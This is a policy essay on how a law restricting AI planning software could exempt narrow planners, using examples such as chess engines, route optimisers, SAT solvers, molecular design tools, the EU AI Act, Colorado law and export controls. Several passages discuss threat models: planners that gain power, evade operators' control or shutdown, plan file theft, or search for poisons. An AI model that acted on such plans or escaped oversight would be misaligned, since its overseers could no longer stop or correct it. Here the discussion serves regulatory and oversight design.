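In some cases the integrator may be a program. InfoQ reports that Google has also published an add-on that lets AI coding tools use AlphaEvolve, and a coding agent can install a free solver and write the code that connects it to other software. The person or company that set the agent to work would then have to be responsible. A student who connects Fast Downward to a toy robot is an integrator too, so the rule would need a threshold below which it doesn't apply, perhaps based on what the actuators can do.

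Inspection would be easiest if the rule exempted only fixed products. A developer would submit a complete product, such as a chess app or a satellite navigation device, with its planner, inputs and outputs already settled. The product would lose its exemption if users gave it a new kind of problem or connected it to new equipment.

A solver library can't qualify for the exemption because its purpose is to let other people supply the problems. Its maintainers would need a licence for software they give away, and many would have no income to pay for one. Large companies could write their own solvers or buy licensed ones, but a university that builds its timetables with a free solver might have to go back to doing them by hand.

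## Exempting by technique, by list or by capability

The tests for action spaces, simulators and actuators suit a free solver badly because they depend on how somebody has set up the planner. A legislature could instead exempt a program because it uses a harmless technique, because its name is on a list, or because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous. Existing laws contain versions of all three rules, and a developer could often apply them before any customer installs the program.

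### Stockfish and the definition of an AI system

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose AI models, and its definition of an AI system excludes a great deal of ordinary software. To meet the definition, a system has to infer "from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets the definition.

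The rest of the definition excludes hardly any planners. A system needs some independence from people, but producing an output that nobody specified exactly is enough. It needs an objective, and minimising a cost counts as one. Its output must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment, and a recommendation can do that. Whether a planner is an AI system therefore depends on whether it infers.

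Here the guidelines point in two directions. They recognise two families of AI technique: machine learning, and methods that work from knowledge people have encoded. The second family includes deductive engines and "search and optimisation methods", which would cover all six kinds of planner. But the guidelines then exclude several groups of systems because they have little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their own output. Two of these groups contain planners:

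- systems that improve, speed up or approximate established methods of mathematical optimisation;
- classical heuristics, which look for approximate solutions by predefined rules or trial and error and do not learn from data.

The guidelines' example of a classical heuristic is a chess program that uses minimax and a heuristic formula for scoring positions. Stockfish fit this description fairly well until 2020, when it began using a neural network trained on data. It no longer fits, although it still takes in a position and outputs a move. The network stops learning before release, but this makes no difference because the guidelines also cover how developers build a system.

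The guidelines' exclusion for optimisation does not appear to cover Stockfish. It applies to machine-learning models that supply "learned approximations, heuristics, or search strategies" while maintaining performance. Stockfish's network does supply a learned approximation, since it estimates the value of a chess position. But the excluded systems use learning to save computation, whereas Stockfish's network slowed the search and made the engine play better by changing which moves it chose. The guidelines distinguish adjustments that improve computational performance from adjustments to how a system makes decisions, and the network appears to be the second kind, which would make Stockfish an AI system.

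Stockfish would then have become an AI system in 2020, through an update that left its task, actions and output unchanged. This matters very little under the EU AI Act, which places no requirements on the vast majority of AI systems. But if a planning restriction used the same wording, version 11 would be exempt and version 12 would need a licence. The volunteers who maintain Stockfish could regain the exemption by restoring the handwritten formula, which would weaken the engine with no benefit to safety.

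The other planners would probably come out as follows:

| Planner | AI system under the guidelines? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Probably not | Its methods are decades old, and its estimates are classical heuristics |
| Delivery optimiser such as ORION | Probably not | Local search is trial and error under fixed rules |
| SAT solver | Unclear | It is a deductive engine, but also a long-established method |
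| Ordinary compiler | No | Its passes apply rules that people wrote |
| STOKE | Probably not | It makes random changes and does not learn from data |
| Molecular design software with neural networks | Yes | The guidelines use drug discovery as an example of machine learning |

A route planner that uses machine learning to predict traffic would be harder to classify. The guidelines exclude a satellite system that predicts demand with machine learning and then allocates bandwidth, which they describe as performing similarly to established methods. By the same reasoning, a route planner could use learned predictions and still be excluded, as long as they did not work much better than established methods.

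An exemption based on whether software uses machine learning would wrongly restrict modern chess engines and software that designs medicines. It would probably exempt a SAT-based planner for stealing files. The absence of machine learning would count in favour of exempting a dangerous planner written by hand.

### Old methods and new ones

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, criticised these exclusions when the guidelines first appeared in February 2025. The passages it criticised are still in the July version. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) is mainly about statistical methods used in decisions such as who receives public benefits. The guidelines list logistic regression as an established method whose improvement is out of scope, but ICCL argues that the same method is covered by the law when it is used on people.

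ICCL's other objections apply directly to planners. The Act's preamble says that inference goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling", and ICCL takes this to mean that any one of the three is enough. Under the guidelines, the excluded optimisation systems can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. A SAT solver reasons in about as literal a sense as software can, so it would be hard to exclude on ICCL's reading.

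The guidelines also suggest that long use may indicate that a system does only basic data processing. ICCL calls this reasoning "bizarre" and argues that a system's age should be irrelevant. Long experience with a method is some evidence about the uses people have already seen, but poor evidence about new ones. Dijkstra's algorithm dates from 1959, and it would find an intruder the shortest path through a computer network as readily as it finds one through a town. Under the guidelines' reasoning, a new algorithm that returned the same routes would have a weaker claim to the exclusion.

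The Commission's guidelines do not offer developers much certainty. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also rules out any exhaustive list of which systems are covered and which are not, and asks readers to assess each system on its own characteristics. That flexibility does little harm while the Act imposes no duties on most AI systems, but a developer who faced a ban would want to know in advance whether a program was legal.

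Developers can also get around a test of technique by using machine learning to find rules and then selling only the rules. The compiler rule that AlphaEvolve wrote for LLVM is 143 lines of ordinary code. The Act's preamble excludes software based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". AlphaEvolve's rule does not meet that description, but an inspector who read the code could not tell whether a person or a machine had written it.

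### Colorado's list of ordinary software

Naming the exempt technologies avoids arguments about inference. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulated high-risk AI systems, defined as those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people in areas such as employment, housing and insurance. It excluded 18 named kinds of technology, including calculators, databases, spell-checking, spreadsheets, firewalls and "artificial intelligence-enabled video games". A chess app could plausibly count as a video game, but none of the other five kinds of planner was on the list.

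The list excluded only software that the definition of a high-risk system already left out, so it couldn't have changed the result of a case. A listed technology lost its exclusion if it made one of these decisions or was a substantial factor in making one, and a system that did neither wasn't high-risk to begin with. The list may still have reassured spreadsheet vendors.

The Act never took effect. Its main duties were to begin in February 2026, but the state postponed them to 30 June. Legislators had been working to revise the Act since Governor Jared Polis signed it, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). A legal challenge by Elon Musk's company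 xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Draft rules from October keep the January date. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties.

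The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), regulates technology that processes personal data and materially influences important decisions about people. It has a list too, and comparing the two shows how such a list ages:

| Entry in 2024 | What happened to it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled video games | Gone |
| Spreadsheets | Only those that require human analysis and use no machine learning or language models |
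| Web hosting "or any similar technology" | Web hosting only |
| Cybersecurity, anti-fraud technology | Moved to a separate list of excluded activities |
| Software that answers consumers' questions | Kept, but only if nobody markets or sets it up for important decisions about people |

Colorado's entry for spreadsheets was a single word in 2024. Two years later it had two conditions, presumably because spreadsheet programs had begun to include language models. Even the longer entry covers Solver, a tool included in Microsoft Excel for decades, which a legislator might not expect. Solver handles integer programmes and could find the cheapest way to send out the depot's 23 pallets. It doesn't need machine learning to do this, and a person reads the result. A planning law that borrowed Colorado's entry would therefore exempt a widely available optimiser, whatever it was used to plan.

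The 2026 list also dropped the general condition that had made the first list redundant. A database is now outside the definition, whatever decisions people base on it, so a company has more reason to call its product a database.

Colorado's new law treats scheduling more carefully, excluding "routine scheduling" and "administrative routing" only where they do not materially influence matters such as a person's eligibility, selection or pay. The exclusion depends on the decision's effect, and "scheduling" is only an illustration. Software that decides which employee takes the early lunch break would normally qualify, but the same program probably wouldn't if it decided how many paid hours each employee gets.

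A list for a planning restriction would presumably name the six kinds of software. Listing SAT solvers would exempt them whatever problem somebody had encoded, and listing molecular design software would exempt it even when it searches for poisons. Leaving either off the list would restrict its harmless users. Harmless software that nobody had thought to list, such as a program that decides when to charge a house's battery, would need a licence until the legislature amended the list.

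The same Colorado law has a clause that would help solver maintainers more than a place on a list. A component supplier does not count as a developer if someone else builds the component into a regulated system without the supplier's actual knowledge. Maintainers of free solvers usually have no such knowledge.

### Exempting models that are not general-purpose

The EU AI Act places separate duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which others use to build many different products. The European Commission published guidelines for identifying these models in July 2025. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the main criterion is that a model was trained using more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text.

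The figure is low for recent language models. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that it corresponds to a model with about a billion parameters trained on a large dataset, and that the Commission's experts compared eight models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters. An earlier draft used 10²² FLOP as its example, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

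A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the amount of data. By that formula, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The distilled chess network had 270 million parameters and 15.3 billion training examples. If each example took up 80 tokens and was used once, training took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fiftieth of the threshold.

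The second half of the criterion matters more for planners, because a model that can't generate language, images or video fails it however much computation was used in training. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the guidelines include weather modelling as an example of a defined task likely to leave a model out of scope. A chess network trained with ten times the threshold amount of computation should be out of scope for the same reason.

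Neither half is decisive, however. A model below the threshold can still be general-purpose, and one above it might not be, depending on whether it shows "significant generality". The guidelines do not define that term, according to Technology's Legal Edge. They are also not binding, though Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

An exemption for everything that isn't a general-purpose model would cover nearly all everyday planners and require much less paperwork than the earlier tests. Its worst mistake among the six kinds would be to exempt the SAT solver, which outputs only true-or-false values whatever problem it is given. The Commission's criterion measures the variety of a model's outputs, which is a poor guide to the variety of problems a planner can solve.

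In molecular design, the exemption would cover a search for poisons but might not cover a large model that designs medicines, because many such models represent each molecule as a string of letters and symbols, which somebody could argue is language. The developer would probably win that dispute by relying on the undefined term "significant generality", but the dispute would have to happen first.

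### Computation in training and in use

The EU AI Act sets a higher figure, 10²⁵ FLOP, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". A planning law could use such a figure alone and exempt any planner trained with less computation. The advantage is that a company's records can show how much computation a training run used. As Osogami explains, the amount is also a fairly good guide to the ability of existing language models, which share the same basic architecture and differ mainly in size and data.

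Planners don't share this pattern. Stockfish plays better with an hour to think than with a second, although its training is the same. A SAT solver uses no training computation, whatever problem it is given. A threshold on training computation would therefore exempt all six kinds of software, including the harmful uses of SAT solvers and molecular design programs. Lowering the threshold could not correct this without catching every planner that uses any machine learning.

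Counting computation during use as well would misclassify chess engines. Suppose Stockfish needs 10,000 operations for each of the 500 million positions it can examine in a second. In an hour it would carry out 1.8 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly what a language model with 400 billion parameters needs to write 17,000 words. A limit low enough to affect what that model could plan in an hour would also restrict chess engines in tournaments.

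Osogami rejects such a limit because researchers know much less about how ability grows with computation in use than with computation in training, and the relationship varies with the task and the method. It is also unclear where one use begins and ends, since one program can store a result and another can build on it. Everyday planners already reuse results this way. A route planner uses shortcuts prepared in advance, and a compiler can use a table of improvements found earlier by a superoptimiser. An inspector who measured only the query or the lookup would miss most of the computation.

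Several people can also run the same randomised search independently. If each run had a 0.1% chance of finding a plan that satisfied the objective disastrously, a thousand runs would have a 63% chance of finding at least one, even if each run stayed well below the limit. And some agents keep learning during use, so they can turn a long search into a learned response that needs hardly any computation the next time.

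### What a planner knows

Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI describes a condition closer to the reason for a restriction, which he calls strategic awareness. A planner has it if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world.

An exemption for planners that lack strategic awareness would correctly cover most everyday software, and for the right reason. The chess program Stockfish models only the 64 squares and the pieces on them. It cannot represent the person who might close the program, so none of the lines of play it searches includes stopping that person. A map of roads or a table of chemical reactions cannot represent that person either.

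An inspector who examines the solver and its encoding together can also use the condition to distinguish the two uses of the truck formula. One encoding represents a truck and two packages, while the other represents control of other people's computers, a modest kind of power. Applying the condition to the solver alone gives either no answer or a reassuring one, so SAT solvers are again the most likely of the six kinds to be misclassified.

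The condition is much harder to apply to a trained network. Carlsmith was unsure about AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar gathers resources, builds armies and takes territory from its opponent, which looks like planning to gain power. But it chooses its actions with a neural network and no explicit search, so an inspector can't simply read its plan. Any power it represents is also power inside a game. If a specialist finds this case difficult, a regulator would struggle with a network trained on company records or military exercises.

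Bengio and colleagues make the related argument that narrow systems lack the knowledge they would need to escape human control. To get around its operators, a program would have to represent that it has operators, and would need some information about how they might stop it and where else it could run. A program trained only on protein structures has no source for this information. Bengio and colleagues add caveats and do not treat narrowness as a guarantee.

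Among planners, the argument is weakest for those whose narrow subject is itself a means of escape. A planner built only to break into computer networks may have no knowledge of chemistry, but it has the knowledge relevant to escape. The argument also doesn't address harm that requires no escape, so an exemption based on it would still exempt planners that search for poisons.

A program with a narrow use can also contain broad knowledge. A company might train a general language model further on delivery records and sell it as a route planner. Customers would see only lists of stops, but the model would still contain much of what it had learned about people, computers and companies. A rule based on the knowledge a planner contains would treat this product differently from an ordinary route planner, even if both returned identical routes. That seems reasonable if the model can do more than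 output routes, but excessive if a small program discards any output that isn't a route.

### Limiting the length of autonomous action

Osogami would limit how many actions a system can take in a row without human involvement, rather than restrict how it works internally. Once developers have removed the inherently dangerous actions, he thinks the remaining danger comes from long combinations of actions, which could gradually create a situation where an otherwise safe action does serious harm.

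Under his rule, a sequence of actions is "acceptable" if its risk of causing a global catastrophe is low, and "strongly acceptable" if that risk is very low. In the simplest version, regulators accept sequences of *T* actions once they have good evidence that every sequence of *T* − 1 actions is strongly acceptable. To allow *T* + 1 actions, they need new evidence that every sequence of *T* actions is strongly acceptable. An agent that reaches the limit before finishing its task has to consult a person.

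The rule ignores the agent's starting circumstances, so a sequence of actions has to be acceptable from any normal starting point. Osogami admits that this may look overly conservative. He reasons that an agent in the open world can observe only a small part of its surroundings, and nobody knows which features would warn of a catastrophe, but the agent can always record its own actions.

There are more long sequences than short ones, though longer sequences are not always more dangerous. The delivery truck had 18 possible actions, which gives 104,976 sequences of four and about 1.9 million sequences of five. Chess has 1,968 possible moves, so two moves can in principle form 3.9 million sequences. Nobody can try them all, so the evidence that every shorter sequence is safe would have to come from testing a sample and reasoning about the rest.

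The count for an engine that plays chess online depends on what regulators regard as an action. Osogami suggests ignoring internal steps and counting only those that affect something outside, such as commands to other software. The billions of positions in the engine's search then wouldn't count, but each move it sent to the website would. If regulators had approved 40 moves, the engine would have to ask a person before playing its 41st. The opponent's replies wouldn't meet this requirement, because the opponent isn't supervising the engine.

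The longest tournament chess game on record lasted 269 moves. Raising the limit from 40 moves to 269 one move at a time would take 229 rounds of evidence that longer games are as harmless as shorter ones, or about 19 years at one round a month. Regulators could avoid this by deciding that chess moves don't count toward the limit because they don't affect anything that matters, but then that decision would exempt the engine, rather than the limit on length.

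For deliveries, the same plan can have very different lengths:

| How the company uses its planner | Actions without human involvement |
|---|---|
| It prints one round of 140 stops for a dispatcher to approve | 1 |
| It sends the 140 stops to one driver's device, one at a time | 140 |
| It does the same for 200 drivers | 28,000 |

The last row follows from Osogami's extension of the rule to several agents. When agents work together, he proposes that regulators examine their joint actions as a tree or a more general graph and limit its size. A central program that directs all the vans could track that size. He has no solution for agents that happen to combine their efforts without communicating.

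The first row is the more serious difficulty for a restriction on planning. Osogami lists generating a document among the elementary actions that are harmless alone, but a document can contain a plan with a thousand steps. If a very capable planner wrote such a plan and people carried it out without understanding it, the planner would have taken a single action. The rule measures how much a system does by itself, so, like the test for actuators, it misses what people do with the system's output. It would misclassify molecular design software because a list of 40,000 poisons could also count as one document. A SAT solver's answer would count as one action too.

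Massalin's superoptimiser ran up to 50,000 candidate programs a second on the processor. It would exceed any plausible limit on actions almost at once if each run counted as an action, but if the runs are internal steps, its only action is reporting the winner.

Osogami would set a separate limit for each type of agent, which partly addresses the mistakes about harmless software. A developer would submit a description of the permitted actions, a proposed limit and how to count towards it, and evidence that sequences shorter than the limit are safe. The evidence could include past performance. Chess engines have played an enormous number of games and companies have used delivery optimisers for decades, so regulators could start with generous limits for both. Developers would still have to apply, so this is a light licence rather than an exemption.

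He acknowledges that developers could exploit loopholes, and relies on legal penalties to deter them. He also presents the rule as a baseline for further research and would keep training computation as one part of a wider system. The rule suits an automated laboratory better than a chess game. Each laboratory experiment is a separate physical event that is easy to count, and a limit of, say, 50 experiments would bring a chemist back into the process before the search went very far.

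## Writing and enforcing the exemption

Under Osogami's rule, every developer would apply to a regulator and wait for it to set a limit. With an exemption, a developer usually reads the law, concludes that it doesn't apply and carries on. This saves everybody time, but much then depends on the wording and on who checks the developer's conclusion.

### One test or all three

The most generous rule would exempt a planner that passes any one of the three tests. It would exempt a program that plans the theft of a file and sends the commands itself, because the program's encoding has a fixed list of 18 actions. The harshest rule would require a planner to pass all three tests. If the simulator test were read strictly, that rule would exempt little besides chess engines that play against themselves.

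As a middle course, a legislature could require every exempt planner to have a closed action space and either to be confined to a simulator or to have no actuators. A closed action space lets an inspector know what a plan could contain. The other two protections both stop a plan from taking effect without a person's agreement, so a planner has little need for both.

| Planner | Any one test | All three tests | Closed action space plus one other |
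|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine playing itself | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Chess engine that plays online | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| Route planner with a human driver | Exempt | Not exempt | Exempt |
| SAT-based planner that steals files automatically | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |
| Language-model agent in a sealed simulator | Exempt | Not exempt | Not exempt |

The middle rule still restricts a harmless chess engine that plays online. A list of actuators that can't hurt anyone, such as a connection to a chess website, would exempt it, but someone would have to keep the list up to date. The rule also exempts an intruder's planner if the intruder reads the plan and types the commands by hand, though laws against computer intrusion already cover that person.

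### Letting developers decide

The EU AI Act will let developers apply an exemption to themselves. Its Annex III lists uses of AI that the Act treats as high-risk, such as recruitment. Under Article 6(3), a provider (roughly, the company that puts a system on the market or into service) may conclude that a system for one of these uses isn't high-risk after all. The system must pose no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. It must also meet at least one of four conditions, which Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes in full. In short, the provider must intend the system to do one of the following:

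- perform a "narrow procedural task";
- improve the result of something a person has already done;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews the result;
- prepare for an assessment that belongs to a listed use.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that the Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly because they are exceptions to protective rules.

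"Narrow" here describes the task, not the software. Freshfields' example of a narrow task is turning unstructured data into structured data. A program that copies details from CVs into a table would probably qualify, however sophisticated it was, but a program that ranked the applicants wouldn't, even if it were only ten lines long.

The provider must document its assessment before release, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to national authorities if they ask. The Commission wanted to end the registration duty in the omnibus, a package of amendments that became law in July 2026. According to the client alert *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), both the Parliament and the Council restored it. EU legislators called registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but deleted two items from the information providers must submit. A provider that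 misclassifies a system risks penalties (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

A planning exemption would also need a public register that lists every claimed exemption. Outsiders could then at least see who had claimed one, which they couldn't do under New York's hiring law. The drawback is that most entries would be for harmless timetable programs.

Nobody yet knows how consistently firms will apply Article 6(3), because the classification rules for listed uses don't take effect until 2 December 2027. The closest evidence is about individuals. In *Self-Service or Not*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) built a web tool that turns the Act's categories into a series of questions and tested it on 78 employees of one company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven classified a real project while the researchers watched, and 67 used the tool alone.

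Twenty-one of the 67 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine of these mentioned the one about whether other EU product laws applied and required an outside assessment. In the smaller group, half of those who answered a follow-up question felt confident using the tool to classify a system by themselves. People often struggled to decide whether their software was an AI system. On the question about prohibited practices, several considered how somebody might misuse the system when they should have considered its intended use, and often misclassified it as a result.

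The study measured difficulty and confidence, so it can't show whether two firms would classify the same product the same way. But Schnitzer and colleagues found that people were more confident when a system had a clear purpose. That is mildly encouraging for route planners, but less so for solvers, whose purpose is less clear.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) leave providers to assess whether their systems are high-risk, under the supervision of national authorities. Under the draft, a provider can't avoid the high-risk classification by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms of service if its advertising promotes them. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. The draft isn't binding, and the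 newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the planned date for a final version.

Splitting a product into parts doesn't help much either. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. Freshfields says a component can stay outside only if it is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work, and doesn't contribute to the high-risk purpose.

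### Who has to prove what

Requiring approval in advance would put the whole burden on developers and would probably overwhelm the authority. Suppose 100,000 companies use a planner and checking each company takes an inspector two working days. An authority with 200 inspectors, each working 200 days a year, would need five years to check every company once.

The opposite rule, under which a planner is exempt until the authority proves otherwise, also fails, because the authority would have to prove facts about connections and procedures that only the company knows. It would also have to wait for evidence of danger, which Cohen thinks regulators can't safely do with the most capable systems.

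It makes more sense to divide the burden according to who has the facts. The company knows which actions its planner can use, where the output goes and who approves it. If it can't produce evidence of these things on request, it should lose the exemption, even if its planner has done no harm. Regulators could then require advance approval only for composite systems that contain a general language model, since an inspector can't tell from the code what such a system might do.

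### How an export control caught security tools

A rule whose wording covers the wrong software will fail even if it divides the burden carefully. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 41 states then coordinated their export controls on weapons and related technology, ran into this problem in 2013. Its members wanted to control the trade in commercial spying tools, so they introduced the term "intrusion software", which roughly means software that evades a computer's defences to take data or make a program follow someone else's instructions. A participant in the later negotiations explained in The Hill that exporters would need licences for platforms that command and deliver such software, and for the technology behind it.

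People who defend computers use many of the same methods as people who break into them. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that Symantec, FireEye and other security companies objected that the definition covered products that protect individual computers, along with other tools that "hook" into a system to modify its code. The control on development technology would also have covered proofs of concept, which researchers write to show that a flaw is real. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) names Metasploit, a widely used tool for testing security, as one that might have needed a licence.

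In May 2015 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed rules to apply the control. Many companies and civil society groups objected. According to WorldECR's *Cyber surveillance* (2018), many feared the rules would discourage legitimate research around the world and harm American security. The department withdrew the proposal. In April 2017 an industry coalition and the trade association BSA (2017) were still calling for controls that covered only their intended targets.

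The original control did have some effect on the trade it was meant for. Just Security reported that VUPEN, a company that sold previously unknown ways of breaking into software, announced it would supply only approved government agencies in approved countries.

In December 2017 the members agreed to fix the problem by defining "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" and making exceptions for both. In the later American version, summarised in Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, technology for developing intrusion software needs no licence under this control if it is exported for either purpose. Katie Moussouris, an independent security researcher, told CyberScoop that people doing such work would no longer have to worry about needing a licence to share their tools abroad. The exceptions also created complications, and lawyers and exporters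 still had enough questions that BIS published a long set of answers, *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022).

A restriction on "AI systems that search for high-scoring plans" has the same fault as the 2013 wording, because it describes a method that harmless and dangerous users share. The 2017 repair would be harder to copy, because an exporter sends particular technology to a particular recipient for a purpose that both can put in writing, while the owner of a SAT solver can use it for a timetable and then for an intrusion. The more useful lesson for drafters is to test the wording on ordinary products before the law passes, since security companies quickly found Wassenaar's mistakes once they had American rules to read.

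### What an inspector can check

An inspector of a narrow-domain planner has four main sources of evidence, each with a weakness:

| Evidence | What the inspector does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Finds the part that generates actions and checks what it can produce | The installed program may differ from the code on display |
| List of interfaces | Compares the declared connections with those the computer reports | Someone can add a connection the next day |
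| Network isolation | Tries to reach an outside address from the machine | A plan can also leave on a memory stick or on paper |
| Log of executed outputs | Matches each action to a plan and a person's approval | The company keeps the log |

The inspector can deal with the first weakness by recompiling the source code and comparing the result with the installed program, bit by bit. This works only if the developer has set up the build process so that the same code always produces the same program. For a chess engine like Stockfish, the comparison would have to include the neural network file.

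Logs are the best evidence that a person approves each plan. Suppose a company claims that a dispatcher approves every delivery round, but one round in a hundred goes out without approval. An inspector who checked 300 rounds at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of these. If it were one in a thousand, the chance would fall to 26%, so it would be better to have a program check every round for a matching approval. The inspector should also compare the log with records that the planning software doesn't control, such as the vans' position data. A log can prove that somebody clicked "approve", but not that they looked at the plan.

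European Union law already provides for some of the necessary expertise. The omnibus sets out codes for the kinds of AI that an outside body can apply to assess, and one code includes systems based on "search and optimisation".

Trade secrets are less of an obstacle to inspecting delivery planners than to inspecting molecular design software. UPS's competitors would like to know how ORION calculates costs and searches for better routes, but an inspector mostly needs to know what the program can output and where the output goes, which is much less sensitive. In molecular design, an inspector has to see the objective function to tell whether a program is looking for medicines or poisons, and that function is often a trade secret.

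The omnibus offers a model for handling business secrets in cases overseen by the Commission's AI Office. The office must respect these secrets when it gives a company access to its file, but it can disclose and use whatever is necessary to prove an infringement. A company that refuses an inspection can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it continues to refuse.

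An inspector can easily check the code of open-source software because anyone can read it. But the interfaces, the network and the logs exist only where somebody has installed the program, so the inspector has to examine the user's system rather than rely on the project's website.

The omnibus treats suppliers similarly. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk AI system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. People who publish tools under a free and open-source licence have no such duty, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. The same exception in a planning law would benefit a solver's maintainers, and users could still study the code.

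### What ends an exemption

An exemption that depends on facts about a system should end when those facts change, but deciding which changes count is difficult. Under the omnibus, most high-risk systems already on the market when the main rules take effect do not have to meet those rules until their design changes significantly. The same applies to further units of the same type and model.

A test based on design would miss much of what matters for planning software, because a customer can connect a route planner to a self-driving van without changing its code. A planning statute would also have to cover new connections and new kinds of action.

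Somebody also has to take over the duties when a system is changed. Under the EU AI Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The omnibus requires the original provider to supply documentation, known limitations and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Suppliers of planning software would have good reason to put this in their licences, and the company that made the change would then have to find the evidence without their help.

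### A sample clause, for illustration

The clause below is an illustration and doesn't come from any existing law or bill.

1. A planner is exempt if the system it belongs to meets condition (a) and either condition (b) or condition (c):
   - (a) before the search began, a named person fixed the list of actions and stated their effects, and no action can add to the list or change what another action does;
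   - (b) the system works only in a simulator, and nobody uses its results outside one;
   - (c) no output takes effect until a person decides to carry it out, and that person has the information, time and authority to reject it.
2. The system includes every program that helps to turn a request into an action, whoever supplies it.
3. Whoever puts the system into use must enter the exemption in a public register and keep evidence that the system meets paragraph 1. The exemption fails if that person can't produce the evidence on request.
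4. The exemption ends when anyone adds a new kind of action, connects the system to new equipment or software, or changes what the search is for. It resumes if the user records new evidence that the system meets paragraph 1. Adding another item of an existing kind, such as a road or a customer, doesn't end it.
5. The authority may disregard any label, division or other arrangement that helps a system to qualify, unless the user shows a substantial reason for it apart from the exemption.

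The last paragraph puts the burden of proof on the user because an authority would find it very hard to show why a company had arranged its software in a certain way.

The first example is a routing product that shows delivery rounds to a dispatcher, who can study each one on a map and change it. A company that uses it is exempt under conditions (a) and (c). An update then adds automatic dispatch. Customers keep the exemption if they leave the new feature off, but a customer that uses it to send rounds straight to sorting machines loses the exemption and can't regain it, since nobody decides on the rounds any more. The restriction is over-inclusive here, because the worst likely result is a parcel on the wrong van.

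If the software sends the rounds to drivers' phones, it is unclear whether a person decides. A driver who sees the whole round and may change the order could count as the person who decides. A driver who sees one address at a time, or who has to justify every departure from the plan, probably couldn't. Two companies with the same software might therefore be treated differently, as employers can be under New York's hiring law.

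Suppose next that a company sells a SAT solver with a translator that accepts any planning problem in a standard notation. A university that uses the package for its timetable can qualify for the exemption, because its staff write the list of actions, such as assigning a class to a room, and check the timetable before publishing it. An intruder who lets the software carry out its plans can't qualify by renaming the computers as cities, because the plans still take effect without anyone approving them.

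The seller's position is less clear. If it only sells copies, it has no duties under the clause, because its customers put the system into use. If it runs the package as an online service, it is arguably the user, and it can't fix a list of actions for problems it hasn't seen. A legislature could settle this by adopting the Commission's approach to products that companies advertise for almost any purpose, but makers of free general planners would then need licences too.

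It can also be unclear whether a system meets condition (a) when its translator is built on a language model. If the search starts as soon as the model writes the actions, the system fails the condition because no person fixed the list. But if the software displays 300 proposed actions and a customer clicks "accept" without reading them, a named person has fixed the list, at least on paper.

The molecular search tool is exempt as long as a chemist reads its candidates and decides which to make. It loses the exemption if the company connects it to a laboratory robot that makes the candidates automatically. If somebody reverses the toxicity term to look for poisons, paragraph 4 also ends the exemption, but only briefly. The user can regain it by recording new evidence, because the list of actions is still closed and a chemist still makes the decision.

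An override might close this gap, and the omnibus contains a possible model. Under the omnibus, AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This exception would be too broad for molecular design, since a program that looks for medicines can also endanger health if it fails.

A narrower override could refer to the purpose of the search, but that purpose may not be clear from the objective function. Chemists routinely adjust the weights in these functions, and they may reduce the penalty for toxicity only because they trust the prediction less. Even a reward for toxicity can be legitimate, because a team working on a cancer drug wants molecules that kill tumour cells.
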